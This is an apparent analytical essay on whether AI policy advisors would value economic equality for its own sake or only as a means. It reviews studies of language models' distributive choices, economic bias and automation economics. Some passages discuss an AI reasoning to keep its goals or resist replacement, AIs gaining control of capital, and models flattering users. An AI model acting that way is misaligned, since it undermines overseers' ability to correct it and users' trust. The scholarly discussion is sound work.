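In another test, nine models had to explain each choice in one short sentence. Eight of them then shared the work less equally, and Shi and colleagues conclude that models become more utilitarian when they think less. Their figures offer little support for this, since the return rose for only five of the nine models and barely changed for two of those five. Hunyuan-TurboS became less equal without producing more, as its Gini coefficient rose from 0.55 to 0.74 and its return fell from 69 to 47.

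### How the question changes the answer

An experiment on older models gives better evidence that models favour the total by default. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to allocate indivisible items among a few people, using problems that an earlier study had put to human subjects. In one example, Ann values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

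| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann and Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | Second | 80 and 40 | 120 |
| First | Second and third | 45 and 65 | 110 |
| Third | First | 35 and 35 | 70 |

The first division has the highest total, the second is best for whoever ends up worse off, and the third is perfectly equal but requires throwing an item away. People asked to find the fairest division often chose the most equal one. The models rarely did, unless it also left nobody preferring someone else's share. When the prompt didn't ask for fairness, the models mostly maximised the total. This total adds up what the items are worth to the people who receive them, so it is closer to a welfare goal than the mayor's return is.

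GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal division when Hosseini and Khanna gave them a list of options, but seemed indifferent to equality when they had to build a division themselves. Building one means searching through many combinations, so the models may have failed to find the division they would have called fairest. It could therefore matter a good deal whether a government asks an advisor to design a tax plan or to choose among plans that officials have already drawn up.

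In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge a share they had been given. The model plays one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one case the whole treasure is worth $236 to this pirate and their share is worth $73, more than a quarter of the total ($59), though another pirate may have a share they would like better. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same cases. Asked whether the share was acceptable, people said yes 73 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, 30 per cent. Asked whether to keep the share or swap it, people kept it 31 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 26 per cent.

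The written reasoning of three other models shows why the choice of question matters. When asked whether a share was acceptable, they usually compared it with a quarter of the treasure or with the other pirates' shares, but when asked about a swap, they mostly considered only their own payoff. The exception was when they already had the share they liked best. So a system may apply a standard of fairness that nobody chose because of how someone phrased the decision.

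The models' swaps fit neither pursuing the group's total nor a concern for equality. All the models made more than 80 per cent of the available swaps that harmed neither side, while people made fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, though a substantial fraction of people did. An agent pursuing the group's total would make such a swap whenever the other pirate gained more than the agent lost. However, the models were playing characters with their own interests, whereas an advisor to a government has no personal share in the resources being divided.

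A more ambitious approach is to measure a model's concern for equality as a single number. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) does this with the power mean, a type of average with an adjustable parameter, p. The paper applies it to losses instead of well-being, so as p rises from 1, the score moves from the plain average loss towards the loss of whoever loses most. Suppose one disaster plan leaves two groups with losses of 80 and 20, and another leaves both with 60. The second plan scores 60 at every p, while the first scores 50 at p = 1, 58 at p = 2 and 64 at p = 3. Lower scores are better, so someone who prefers the second plan must have a p above about 2.3. Each choice between plans like these narrows the range of possible p, and the method needed at most ten questions on average.

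The four models gave no stable number. In a disaster-relief scenario, all of them ended up close to the plain average when the search began at p = 1, but they came out more egalitarian when it began at the other extreme. Becquey and colleagues suspect that the models stick to whatever position the first questions seem to imply, perhaps to please the user. If so, an advisor may sound utilitarian to a minister who opens with questions about efficiency and egalitarian to one who opens with questions about the poorest.

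### Dividing a national budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 the more realistic task of dividing the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion) among twelve areas. The prompt described each country's main problems but set no goal. Each model produced six budgets per country, for a total of 48.

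| Area | Average share in the models' budgets | Approximate actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 14–15% | 40–45% |
| Health | 19% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 11% | 5–6% |
| Families and children | 6% | 8–10% |
| Housing | 9% | 1–3% |

The comparison exaggerates the gap. The actual shares for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing add up to more than 90 per cent of spending, which leaves almost nothing for education, justice or the environment, which the models also had to fund. But even if those areas received a third of the money, pensions would still get about 28 per cent, nearly twice what the models gave them.

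Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect what people talk about. The housing crisis and youth unemployment are constantly in the news, while pensions are discussed less even though they cost far more. This explanation fits the results better than any distributive goal does. Moving money from pensions to housing might help or hurt poorer people, depending on who receives each, so a model that aimed for equality would have to take the recipients into account.

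The models also disagreed. Claude gave pensions 26 per cent of the Spanish budget, while GPT-4o gave them 8 per cent. Only Claude changed its priorities much between countries, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each produced almost the same budget for both countries, even though the prompts described different problems. An advisor whose goal is welfare ought to respond to such differences in need.

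These budgets could influence people who never intend to follow them. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments by Jillian Fisher and colleagues in which people divided public money before and after talking to a politically slanted model. The participants' choices moved towards the model's slant, even when it conflicted with their own politics.

### Whether stated preferences work as goals

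Karten and colleagues built a tax planner from a language model and instructed it to raise a stated total of workers' weighted utility, so its goal does not have to be guessed. The planner did redistribute to raise that total. In one setting, its tax schedule raised the total by 93 per cent over the American schedule, compared with 114 per cent for a schedule that the researchers found by trial and error. In another, where the researchers could calculate the best rates from a formula, the planner set lower rates throughout, which preserved more work but redistributed less than its goal required. An advisor that values equality only as a means to a higher total can therefore redistribute too little because it is not good enough at working out how to raise the total.

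Most models have no such instruction, so researchers have to infer their preferences from their choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these inferred preferences motivate the models. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two public policies, or saving lives in one country or another. The choices formed consistent rankings, which correctly predicted about 94 per cent of new choices. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks framed as competitions, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

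The models did not write better when the prize was something they ranked highly, which suggests that their rankings do not work like goals. Judges who could not see the prizes preferred the entry with the higher-ranked prize 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, since judges preferred the entries written after a direct appeal to try hard 77 per cent of the time.

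This counts against treating a model's stated liking for equality as a goal that it will work towards, but it doesn't show that the liking has no effect on advice. Prizes that most people would consider harmful did make the entries worse, so consequences mattered in some cases. Zhou and Ackerman also mention that Slama and colleagues found that models' advice about donations followed their measured preferences, even though their performance on tasks mostly did not. An advisor can favour equality without any extra effort, by recommending one plan over another.

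Questionnaires are nevertheless a poor guide to what a model will do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 standard preference tests, some of which measure dislike of unequal payoffs. The models then played three games in which each player's interest conflicts with the group's. The preferences measured by the tests did not consistently predict how the models played. Preferences that the researchers inferred from one game did help predict play in the others, so the models' behaviour had some consistency that the tests did not detect.

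Abels and colleagues point out that a cooperative move can come from concern for the other player, from an expectation that the favour will be returned, or from a mistake about what the other player will do. A model could likewise recommend a progressive tax for different reasons. To find out whether the reason is instrumental, researchers would have to vary the consequences of the tax and see whether the recommendation changes.

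Models also differ in what they would count towards a total. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) reports an experiment in which 21 models and a group of people decided whether a human or an AI should do a task, given how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the work. They therefore had to weigh output against well-being. On average, people wanted about 3.5 points of enjoyment to make up for a point of accuracy. Thirteen of the models differed significantly from people, and eight of these required more enjoyment, between about 4 and 25 points. So two current models could agree on all the facts but disagree about a policy because one favors output more and the other favors well-being more.

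### What models believe about economic causes

An advisor whose concern for equality is instrumental also needs correct beliefs about what policies do. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested such beliefs on 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding is that some cause raised or lowered some outcome in a particular setting. Four language models, which were not shown the results, judged which direction supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. The two sides' predicted expectations differed for 1,056 findings. They tend to disagree about questions like how a higher minimum wage affects employment. Two economics professors checked a sample of the classifications and accepted 94 and 98 per cent of them.

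In 878 of the contested cases, the published result matched what one side expected: the pro-government side in 507 and the pro-market side in 371. Twenty models read a description of each setting and predicted the result. On average they correctly predicted 70 per cent of the pro-government findings and 60 per cent of the pro-market ones, and 17 of the 20 did better on the pro-government findings. The last column of the table shows the direction of their errors, calculated as the percentage that favoured the government side minus the percentage that favoured the market side.

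| Model | Correct, pro-government findings | Correct, pro-market findings | Lean of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 76% | 55% | +17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66% | 48% | +6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 64% | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 83% | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 70% | −6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 72% | −10 |

The three exceptions were the last three models in the table. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 13 points in the usual direction, so a model's developer does not predict which way it leans. Lee and colleagues note that the most recent releases in their sample generally did better on pro-market findings than earlier ones.

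Some of the gap in accuracy could arise without any ideological lean. Suppose a model knows the answer in half the cases and guesses in the rest, choosing the pro-government answer 58 per cent of the time because 58 per cent of these findings are pro-government. It will be right about 79 per cent of the pro-government findings and 71 per cent of the pro-market ones, a gap of 8 points, but its mistakes will be split equally between the two sides. GPT-5.2 comes close to this pattern, with a gap of 10 points and an almost even split of errors.

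The lean of the errors is therefore the better measure of bias, and it is smaller than the gap suggests. It averages +2 for the 13 closed models, which their developers don't release for download, and +7 for the seven open ones. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 leans further towards the market side than the average open model leans towards the government side. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the published findings may themselves be a skewed sample of what is true, because economists choose which questions to study and journals choose which answers to publish.

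The average gap in accuracy on welfare and redistribution, the most relevant topic for an advisor on equality, was 14.7 points. Only healthcare had a larger gap, at 20.2 points, while trade had almost none. The figure for welfare and redistribution is based on at most 92 findings, so it is much less certain than the overall gap. When the researchers compared findings of similar difficulty, the overall gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, so little of it comes from one side's findings being harder to predict.

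The lean seems to begin with the training text, and instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, can increase it. Lee and colleagues compared two Qwen models before and after this stage. Both became more accurate overall, but their gaps widened, from 11.5 to 16.4 points in one model and from 9.9 to 20.3 in the other.

People often defend a conclusion because their party holds it, but models may not make mistakes for this reason. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeats four studies of political reasoning and finds that models without an assigned personality don't reproduce the human pattern. A simpler explanation for their mistakes is that models fall back on what usually sounds right. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests them on 40 published evaluations of real policies. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by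 26.7 points when the true result was intuitive, but by only 13.8 points when it was counter-intuitive. The classification is rough, since the people who checked it agreed only moderately about which results were counter-intuitive. Still, step-by-step reasoning seems to help less with counter-intuitive results, which is where an advisor would need it most.

### How a causal error becomes bad advice

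Suppose a ministry asks an output-goal advisor about 100 redistributive programmes, half of which would raise output and half of which would lower it. The advisor recommends a programme only if it predicts a gain. With the average accuracy that Lee and colleagues found, it judges about 35 of the 50 good programmes and 30 of the 50 harmful ones correctly. If every mistake reverses the recommendation, it recommends 20 programmes that would lower output and rejects 15 that would raise it. These errors would make the advisor lean towards redistribution, and the ministry might wrongly conclude that it cares about equality.

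An advisor that cares directly about distribution would make the same causal mistakes, but fewer of them would change its advice, because it has another reason to support programmes that narrow the gap. A welfare-goal advisor is in between, because the direct benefit of more equal incomes can keep a small error about growth from changing its recommendation, as in the earlier example of lowering the Gini by one point. Errors about whether a programme reaches poor people at all would mislead all three advisors.

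Such mistakes are hard for users to catch. If people read in a model's answer that a tax credit raises employment, most will take this as a summary of the research. Asking a second model may not help much, since most of the 20 models erred in the same direction.

An instrumental advisor should at least correct itself when it sees better evidence. In what seems to be the closest published test, Lee and colleagues showed models a related finding and its result before asking for a prediction. This did not reliably help. When the pro-market answer was correct, the models chose it slightly less often on average after seeing a pro-market example than with no example. But the examples came from other studies of other causes and outcomes, so a model had no strong reason to change its answer. The sets of findings tested with and without examples also differed somewhat, which makes small changes hard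 to interpret.

A direct test would be to ask a model to choose between two tax plans for a country, show it strong evidence about how inequality affects growth there, and ask again. In half the trials the evidence would show that inequality slows growth, and in the other half that it speeds growth up. If the model cares about equality only for its effects, its advice should change with the evidence. If it values equality for its own sake, its advice should change less, and it should still favour some equality in a case like Parfit's Divided World, where equal shares bring no further benefits. The test would also have to rule out flattery, because a model may treat the evidence as a hint about what the user wants to hear. Researchers could check for this by having the user say they hope the evidence is wrong.

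## Whether a concern held only as a means would last

Suppose an advisor changes its recommendation when the evidence about growth changes, so its concern for equality is evidently a means. According to step 5 of the argument, it will go on favouring equality, but that depends on its reasons lasting. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people usually don't drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone. They want chocolate as much as before, but the trip would no longer get them any. An advisor's support for equal shares could likewise end without any change in its goal.

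### How the reasons can lapse

The evidence may change. An advisor that relied on *The Spirit Level* would have had to drop part of its case for equality when the 2025 meta-analysis found that inequality had no average effect on well-being. Findings on growth have reversed more often. An advisor whose goal was output, and that followed the best-known work at the time, would have favoured equality in 1996, opposed it in 2000 after Forbes's paper, and favoured it again in 2014 after the IMF's.

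Circumstances can also change while the evidence stays the same. The talented girl in the earlier example worked instead of going to school because she would have had to repay 50 to borrow the 20 she needed. If a bank begins to lend at the rate that savers earn, she repays only 30 and keeps 40 of her adult earnings, more than the 25 she would get by working. She now goes to school without help, and the output-goal advisor has no further reason to move money to her family. Galor and Moav's model ends the same way, with families no longer short of money for school and inequality no longer affecting growth.

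An advisor that favours equality only as a means may drop it when a cheaper means appears. Suppose unrest would cost a country 3 per cent of its output each year. Fairer shares would prevent it at a cost of 1 per cent, lost in redistribution, and policing would prevent it at a cost of 2 per cent. An output-goal advisor recommends fairer shares. If better surveillance cuts the cost of policing to 0.5 per cent, the advisor recommends policing instead, although the poor are as poor as before and may have more grievances. A welfare-goal advisor would stay with fairer shares as long as their direct benefit was worth more than 0.5 per cent of income, and it would also count how unpleasant it is to live under surveillance.

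Finally, someone with an interest in the outcome may choose what evidence the advisor sees. Suppose a business group sends it accurate findings about every setting in which inequality helps growth, and nothing about the others. If growth effects have the mean and spread that Capretti and Tonni estimated, the average effect in the selected settings is +0.047, compared with −0.016 across all settings. An output-goal advisor that treated these findings as representative would turn against equality. A welfare-goal advisor that did the same would turn against the one-point cut in the Gini if it discounted at 1 per cent, but not at 5 per cent, because its limit would then be 0.074.

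An advisor that knew how the group had picked its findings could correct for the selection. But it would need other sources to learn this, and the group or a ministry that shared its interests might control those too. Selected evidence would also mislead an advisor that valued equality for its own sake, but it would affect the advice less.

### Why an agent guards its ends and not its means

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, an argument Bostrom restates. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that nobody has to program these subgoals in, because they follow from the assumption that the system acts rationally. One of these subgoals is to keep the system's final goals unchanged.

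An AI that wants only to make paperclips might be told that preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. According to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), it would choose between the goals by which one leads to more paperclips. It will normally keep its goal, since an AI that has stopped caring about paperclips will make fewer of them. But it might have reason to give up its goal if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened it with something even worse for paperclip production.

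The advisor that adds up the square roots of incomes can apply the same reasoning to the two tax plans. By its present standard, Plan A scores 17.9 and Plan B scores 18.7. With an output goal it would recommend Plan A, so it has a reason to advise against replacing its present goal. But suppose it learns that Plan B would lose a fifth of total income instead of a tenth, with every household's income shrinking in proportion. Plan B would then score only about 17.6, and recommending Plan A would serve the advisor's goal better. Neither Omohundro's nor Bostrom's argument gives it a reason to keep preferring Plan B.

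As long as equal shares raise the total, an advisor that values them only as a means still has reason to resist anyone who uses false evidence to argue against them, because believing that evidence would lower the total. This protects the advisor's beliefs about equality only as long as they are correct.

All this describes what a rational agent has reason to do. A language model with no single goal may not reason this way. Even an advisor that has reason to keep its goal may be unable to stop its developers from changing that goal.

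### What full automation would do to the reasons

Full automation is the largest change in circumstances that economists have discussed. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay about it, *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They use the term for a world where capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute. People might still work, but production would not require their labor.

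The essay starts from Piketty's claim, in a book of 2013, that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Machines have needed workers, so as the rich built more machines, each machine earned less and wages rose. Whether this correction works depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, ε. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital, firms use ε per cent more capital per worker. In the standard model,

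capital income / labour income = constant × (capital per worker)^(1 − 1/ε).

Suppose capital receives a third of all income. If ε is 0.5, doubling capital per worker lowers capital's share to 20 per cent. If ε is 2, the same doubling raises the share to 41 per cent, and ten doublings raise it to 94 per cent. Most estimates of ε are below 1, but Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robotics to push it above 1.

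Once nearly all income comes from capital, differences in saving and returns can compound without wages to offset them. If a rich family's capital grows by 7 per cent a year and a poorer family's by 5 per cent, and the rich family starts with 10 times as much, it has 66 times as much after a century. That ratio can keep growing without limit, even though the Gini coefficient can't exceed 1. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines for underused workers to operate.

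If the goal is output, this removes most of the case for equality. Educating the girl would add nothing to output if a machine could do her future job more cheaply, so investing the 20 in machines would raise output more. Redistribution would no longer reduce income by discouraging work, which is usually the main argument against it, but it would slow growth more by reducing saving, because capital would drive growth. Suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year, rich families save 80 per cent of any extra income and poor families save 20 per cent. Moving a tenth of national income from rich to poor then lowers saving by 6 per cent of national income and growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, which leaves output 26 per cent lower after 50 years.

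Trammell and Patel add that if large investors earn higher returns than small ones, concentrated ownership is efficient. An advisor that pursues total output would then have a reason to favour it. They also note that a state with a robotic army could suppress a revolution without any popular support, which would be a cheaper way to deal with unrest than giving people fair shares.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply a similar argument to governments and companies. States that rely on oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing people's work, and Drago and Laine predict that powerful actors who rely on AI for revenue will likewise lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. According to the project's website, markets now reward such investment because people are both producers and consumers. The comparison with oil is only suggestive,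 since some oil-rich countries with strong institutions, such as Norway, have looked after their citizens well. But those countries had other reasons to do so, which an advisor with an output goal would lack.

A welfare goal has the opposite effect, because the gap in marginal utility widens. With logarithmic well-being, an advisor will accept losing up to 80 per cent of a small transfer from someone with 5 times the recipient's income, and up to 99.9 per cent if the giver has 1,000 times as much. The next table uses Gini figures from Trammell and Patel and the same lognormal calculation as the earlier example of a one-point cut in the Gini.

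| Income Gini | Situation | A one-point cut does as much good as raising all incomes by |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | United States now, before redistribution | 1.6% |
| 63 | Highest on record, South Africa in 2014 | 3.4% |
| 75 | United States if all income came from capital and all capital earned the same | 5.6% |
| 95 | Possible level after full automation, if everyone saved and earned returns at the same rates | 36% |

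A rise in the Gini coefficient from 42 to 95 would lower average well-being as much as dividing everyone's income by about 34. A fully automated economy might grow that much, in which case average well-being could still rise, but sharing the income more equally would add a great deal to it. This estimate assumes that log incomes follow a bell curve, which fits badly if many people have no income. Redistribution would then be even more urgent if well-being is logarithmic in income.

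The welfare-goal advisor would still have to weigh this benefit against slower growth. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, it would give up at most 0.30 percentage points of yearly growth to lower the Gini from 95 to 94, but only 0.016 points to lower it from 42 to 41. A very patient advisor would give up much less, and could postpone redistribution for generations.

### Three replies about automation

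In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70 or 80 per cent, but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. Unless machines can replace people perfectly in every task, labour's share falls to zero only if capital keeps accumulating forever. For that to happen, the return on one more machine must always exceed depreciation plus the 3 to 5 per cent that savers want in return for delaying their spending. Fast progress makes last year's machines obsolete, so depreciation might be 30 per cent a year. Investors would then need a return of at least 33 per cent, however many machines there already were.

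If Albrecht is right, an advisor whose goal is output would keep some reason to educate people for a long time, though that reason would gradually weaken. The pace of this change is more reassuring than its direction, since a fall in labour's share of income from two thirds to a quarter could already shift a lot of public investment from schools to machines.

Albrecht also argues against Trammell and Patel's remedy, a steep global tax on capital. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, a 20 per cent tax on capital income means capital must earn 6.25 per cent before tax. Investors build fewer machines until returns rise to that level, and wages fall because each worker has fewer machines to work with. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still avoid the tax by saving less.

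This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but it leaves out what the government does with the revenue. Once wages are a small part of income, a transfer can easily be worth more to workers than the wages they lose. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would be inefficient. In a note added in January 2026, they say that in a simple capital-driven economy, a flat consumption tax paid back to everyone equally would distort nothing. But it would leave the ownership of capital concentrated. A welfare-goal advisor might well prefer this tax unless it expected the owners to use their power against everyone else.

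In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology writer Ben Thompson argues that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything, and it may not matter who owns the robots. He also finds it odd to assume that property law would stay the same while AI became so capable. And he expects people to keep paying for company, art and conversation because they come from humans, much as new jobs appeared after machines took over farm work.

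Thompson's first point explains how there could be enough for everyone, but not how people with no income would get any of it. It also suggests that the welfare goal supports equality only up to a limit. If extra income stops improving people's lives above some level, an advisor with that goal would bring everyone up to that level and then ignore the gap between a comfortable person and someone who owns a galaxy. The common-pool planner also shared more equally when the pool was full, but it did so because its players could all contribute.

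In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but thinks they have assumed away the bigger problems. If AIs manage investments better than people do and can own property, they will end up with most of the capital. Human owners might lose control of their capital anyway, and voters who no longer matter economically or militarily might lose control of the state. He thinks that if people did keep control, a very small tax would give everyone more than they can now imagine. People without capital would still need that tax or private charity, because falling prices don't help someone with no income.

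Mowshowitz also cites the 2025 meta-analysis to question whether inequality would be a problem in itself. This stretches the evidence a long way, since no country in the studies had a Gini near 95. He takes more seriously the worry that wealth turns into political power. His argument about control matters most for an advisor. An advisor with a welfare goal could have excellent reasons to recommend the small tax, but the people in power might not want to hear them.

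### The IMF's changing interest in inequality

The IMF offers a human example of concern for equality as a means. Its mandate is economic and financial stability, and it calls issues that bear on that mandate "macrocritical". Ostry and colleagues' 2014 paper gave it a reason of this kind to care about inequality. By 2021, the IMF counted social inequality among the macrocritical issues in its review of surveillance (the regular assessment of member countries' economies), according to *IMFC Chair's Statement Analysis Annual Meetings 2025* (2025) by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank.

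In April 2025, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent accused the IMF of "mission creep" into climate change, gender and social issues, as Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025) reports. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, took the criticism to include inequality. The United States is the IMF's largest shareholder. The Center for Global Development notes that Bessent promised to work with the IMF and the World Bank only "so long as they can stay true to their missions".

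By October 2025 the IMF had closed its climate and gender divisions, which dealt with subjects it had called macrocritical. The Bretton Woods Project's *Annual Meetings 2025 Wrap-up* (2025) describes this as bowing to American pressure. In July 2026 the IMF's strategy director, Christian Mumssen, listed five priorities in a speech published as *Adapting the IMF to a Changing World* (IMF, 2026): shocks, external imbalances, debt, financial stability and support for countries with balance-of-payments problems. Inequality was not among them, though Mumssen said the benefits of AI should be widely shared. In October 2026, Bessent praised the IMF for "making progress at getting back to basics" and said it had to go further (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026)).

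The IMF kept working on inequality. In December 2025 its own evaluators asked it to explain better how its budget advice affects distribution, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026). The Jamaica Observer (2026) reported in February that the IMF expected that a shift in US policy would cut the incomes of the poorest and raise poverty. In August the IMF released a paper on public debt and wealth inequality.

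New evidence does not seem to explain why the IMF changed its priorities. There were good reasons to doubt its research on inequality and growth. Kraay had criticised the statistical method in 2015, and Jäntti and colleagues had criticised the data in 2020. But the IMF gave inequality a formal place in its surveillance in 2021, after both criticisms, and shifted away from such subjects after the American demands of 2025. The US Treasury called climate, gender and social issues "extraneous items" disconnected from the IMF's core mandate. It did not cite new findings that inequality was harmless to growth, and Capretti and Tonni still found a small average harm in their 2026 meta-analysis.

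So the timing and the stated reasons both suggest political pressure. The case is less clear for inequality than for climate and gender, because no source reports that the IMF closed a division for inequality. Some of the neglect also began before Bessent took office. An Oxfam report described by Regfollower found that the IMF's tax advice to member countries from 2022 to 2024 mostly left out taxes on wealth.

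Unlike an AI with one goal, the IMF has staff with values of their own, but a government could treat an AI advisor in much the same way. It could instruct the advisor to leave distribution out of its reports without disputing that inequality slows growth. An advisor whose goal was output could object only that the instruction might reduce output. If the government also stopped collecting data on inequality, a later advisor would find it harder to discover what the country was losing.

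### Why a means might persist anyway

People often keep to a means without checking each time whether it still works. The British philosopher R. M. Hare defended this habit in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Hare was a utilitarian, but he thought that people who calculated the best action on every occasion would make mistakes, run out of time and favour themselves. He thought they would do better to follow fairly simple rules in daily life (the "intuitive level") and calculate only when choosing the rules or settling conflicts between them (the "critical level").

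An advisor could have the same reason to adopt a rule that favours more equal shares. In the earlier example, the one-point cut was right in 68 per cent of settings for a welfare-goal advisor with a discount rate of 1 per cent. Suppose the advisor judged each setting separately and got 65 per cent of them right, which is close to the models' average accuracy on contested economic findings. If every mistake did equal harm, following the rule would do less harm. A business group would also find the rule harder to overturn with a few well-chosen studies.

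But Hare's argument doesn't guarantee that the advisor will always keep the rule. The advisor chose it at the critical level and can drop it there. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, which would need no rules because it could always work out the best action. As an advisor gets better at judging individual cases, it becomes more like the archangel and has less reason to keep the rule.

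A government's need to keep its promises is a more durable reason. A family deciding whether to keep a child in school for ten years needs to know that the grant will last. If an advisor recommended ending the grant each time a new study came out, families would stop relying on it and it would lose much of its benefit. So even an output-goal advisor has reason to change such policies slowly. The same reason applies to policies that favour the rich, since investors also want stable taxes.

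In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill described a more thorough kind of persistence, in which people come to want a means for itself. He observed that people first want money for what it buys, but many come to want it for itself, and some want to have it more than to spend it. He thought that power, fame and virtue could also become ends through long association with the happiness they bring. Equality could become an end in the same way, since someone who grew up in a country where fair shares kept the peace might go on caring about them even after the police could keep the peace more cheaply.

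An ideally rational agent of Bostrom's kind would drop a concern for equality once it stopped raising the total, but trained systems may keep it out of habit. Training gave the common-pool planner a policy that raised the total in its games. In a different game, the planner would go on applying that policy, without checking whether equal shares still raised the total, until someone retrained it. A language model could pick up a similar habit from people. If it learned from officials who favoured equal shares because they thought these helped growth, it might learn the preference without the reason, and keep it when the reason no longer applied.

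Habits like these are hard to rely on. Nobody chooses how strong they are, and since training produced them by accident, further training can remove them by accident too. A system could just as well acquire a habit of favouring efficiency. An outdated habit of redistribution could also do harm, for example by continuing a salary cap that benefits no one.

### When readiness to revise is a merit

A lasting concern for equality has so far looked like the better outcome, but one that gives way to other goals also has some merit. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2025) compares two cooks. The first, whose final goal is to bake a chocolate cake, doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. The second is fetching cocoa powder for a cake and wants the oven and eggs to stay intact, because they are still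 needed to bake it. Pursuing a subgoal comes with unstated limits on how much one may damage other subgoals.

In a restaurant, a chef who doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow also has reason not to use up ingredients that other dishes may need. If several chefs share the kitchen, each has reason to behave predictably and tell the others where the eggs are. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to corrigibility, which in AI safety means roughly that a system lets people correct it and doesn't get in their way. They suggest building AI whose top-level goals are all of this milder kind, with no final goal above them.

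In the comments under the post, one reader pointed out that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and that an AI may share no such purpose with the people around it. The same reader predicted that an agent with only widely useful subgoals would fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that the limits would forbid this wherever it interfered with what others were trying to do. Nobody has yet defined those limits mathematically, so the proposal remains a research idea.

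An advisor that values equality only as a means to total well-being has reason not to recommend redistribution that would wreck the schools or the tax base. It also has reason to accept correction if a minister shows that a programme isn't reaching the poor. An advisor that wanted only equal incomes could recommend making everyone equally destitute.

Whether it is good for an advisor to give up the concern depends on what has happened to the people it helped. If the bank begins to lend at a fair rate, the girl can get her schooling without the transfer, and an advisor that kept recommending it would waste money. If a machine takes the job she was training for, she needs help at least as much as before. An advisor that pursues output would stop recommending help for her in both cases. An advisor that pursues welfare would also stop recommending the transfer for schooling in both cases, but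 after automation it would recommend giving her an income instead.

The source of an advisor's evidence matters as much as its goal. A government could require the advisor to state in advance which findings would change its advice, to use studies that no interested party had picked, and to wait for independent confirmation before withdrawing support that people depend on. These rules would slow down a lobbyist who brought favourable studies, but they would also delay the response to new evidence that was right. They would not help the girl if her country's advisor pursued output, because the evidence that she no longer added to output would be accurate.

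## Giving an advisor a direct concern for distribution

An output-goal advisor would help the girl whose future job a machine has taken only if its designers changed its goal. They could give it a welfare goal, but that goal adds up well-being regardless of who has it, and can lead the advisor to give the least to people who gain least from money. Philosophers have proposed three ways to go further: valuing equality for its own sake, giving extra weight to gains for the worse off, and making sure everyone has enough.

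### Three alternatives to the sum

An egalitarian in the strict sense thinks it bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, limits this to inequalities that people neither chose nor deserved, and objects to them because they are unfair. Nearly all egalitarians also care how well off people are, so a formula for their view has to combine the two. A simple one multiplies average well-being by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. For three people, with u₁ the worst off and u₃ the best off, this comes to

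equality score = (5u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃) / 9.

Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, list this formula among several that make a planner averse to inequality.

On the priority view, a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. One way to express this is to add up the square roots of people's well-being, which ranks outcomes as the power mean with p = 1/2 does:

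priority score = √u₁ + √u₂ + √u₃.

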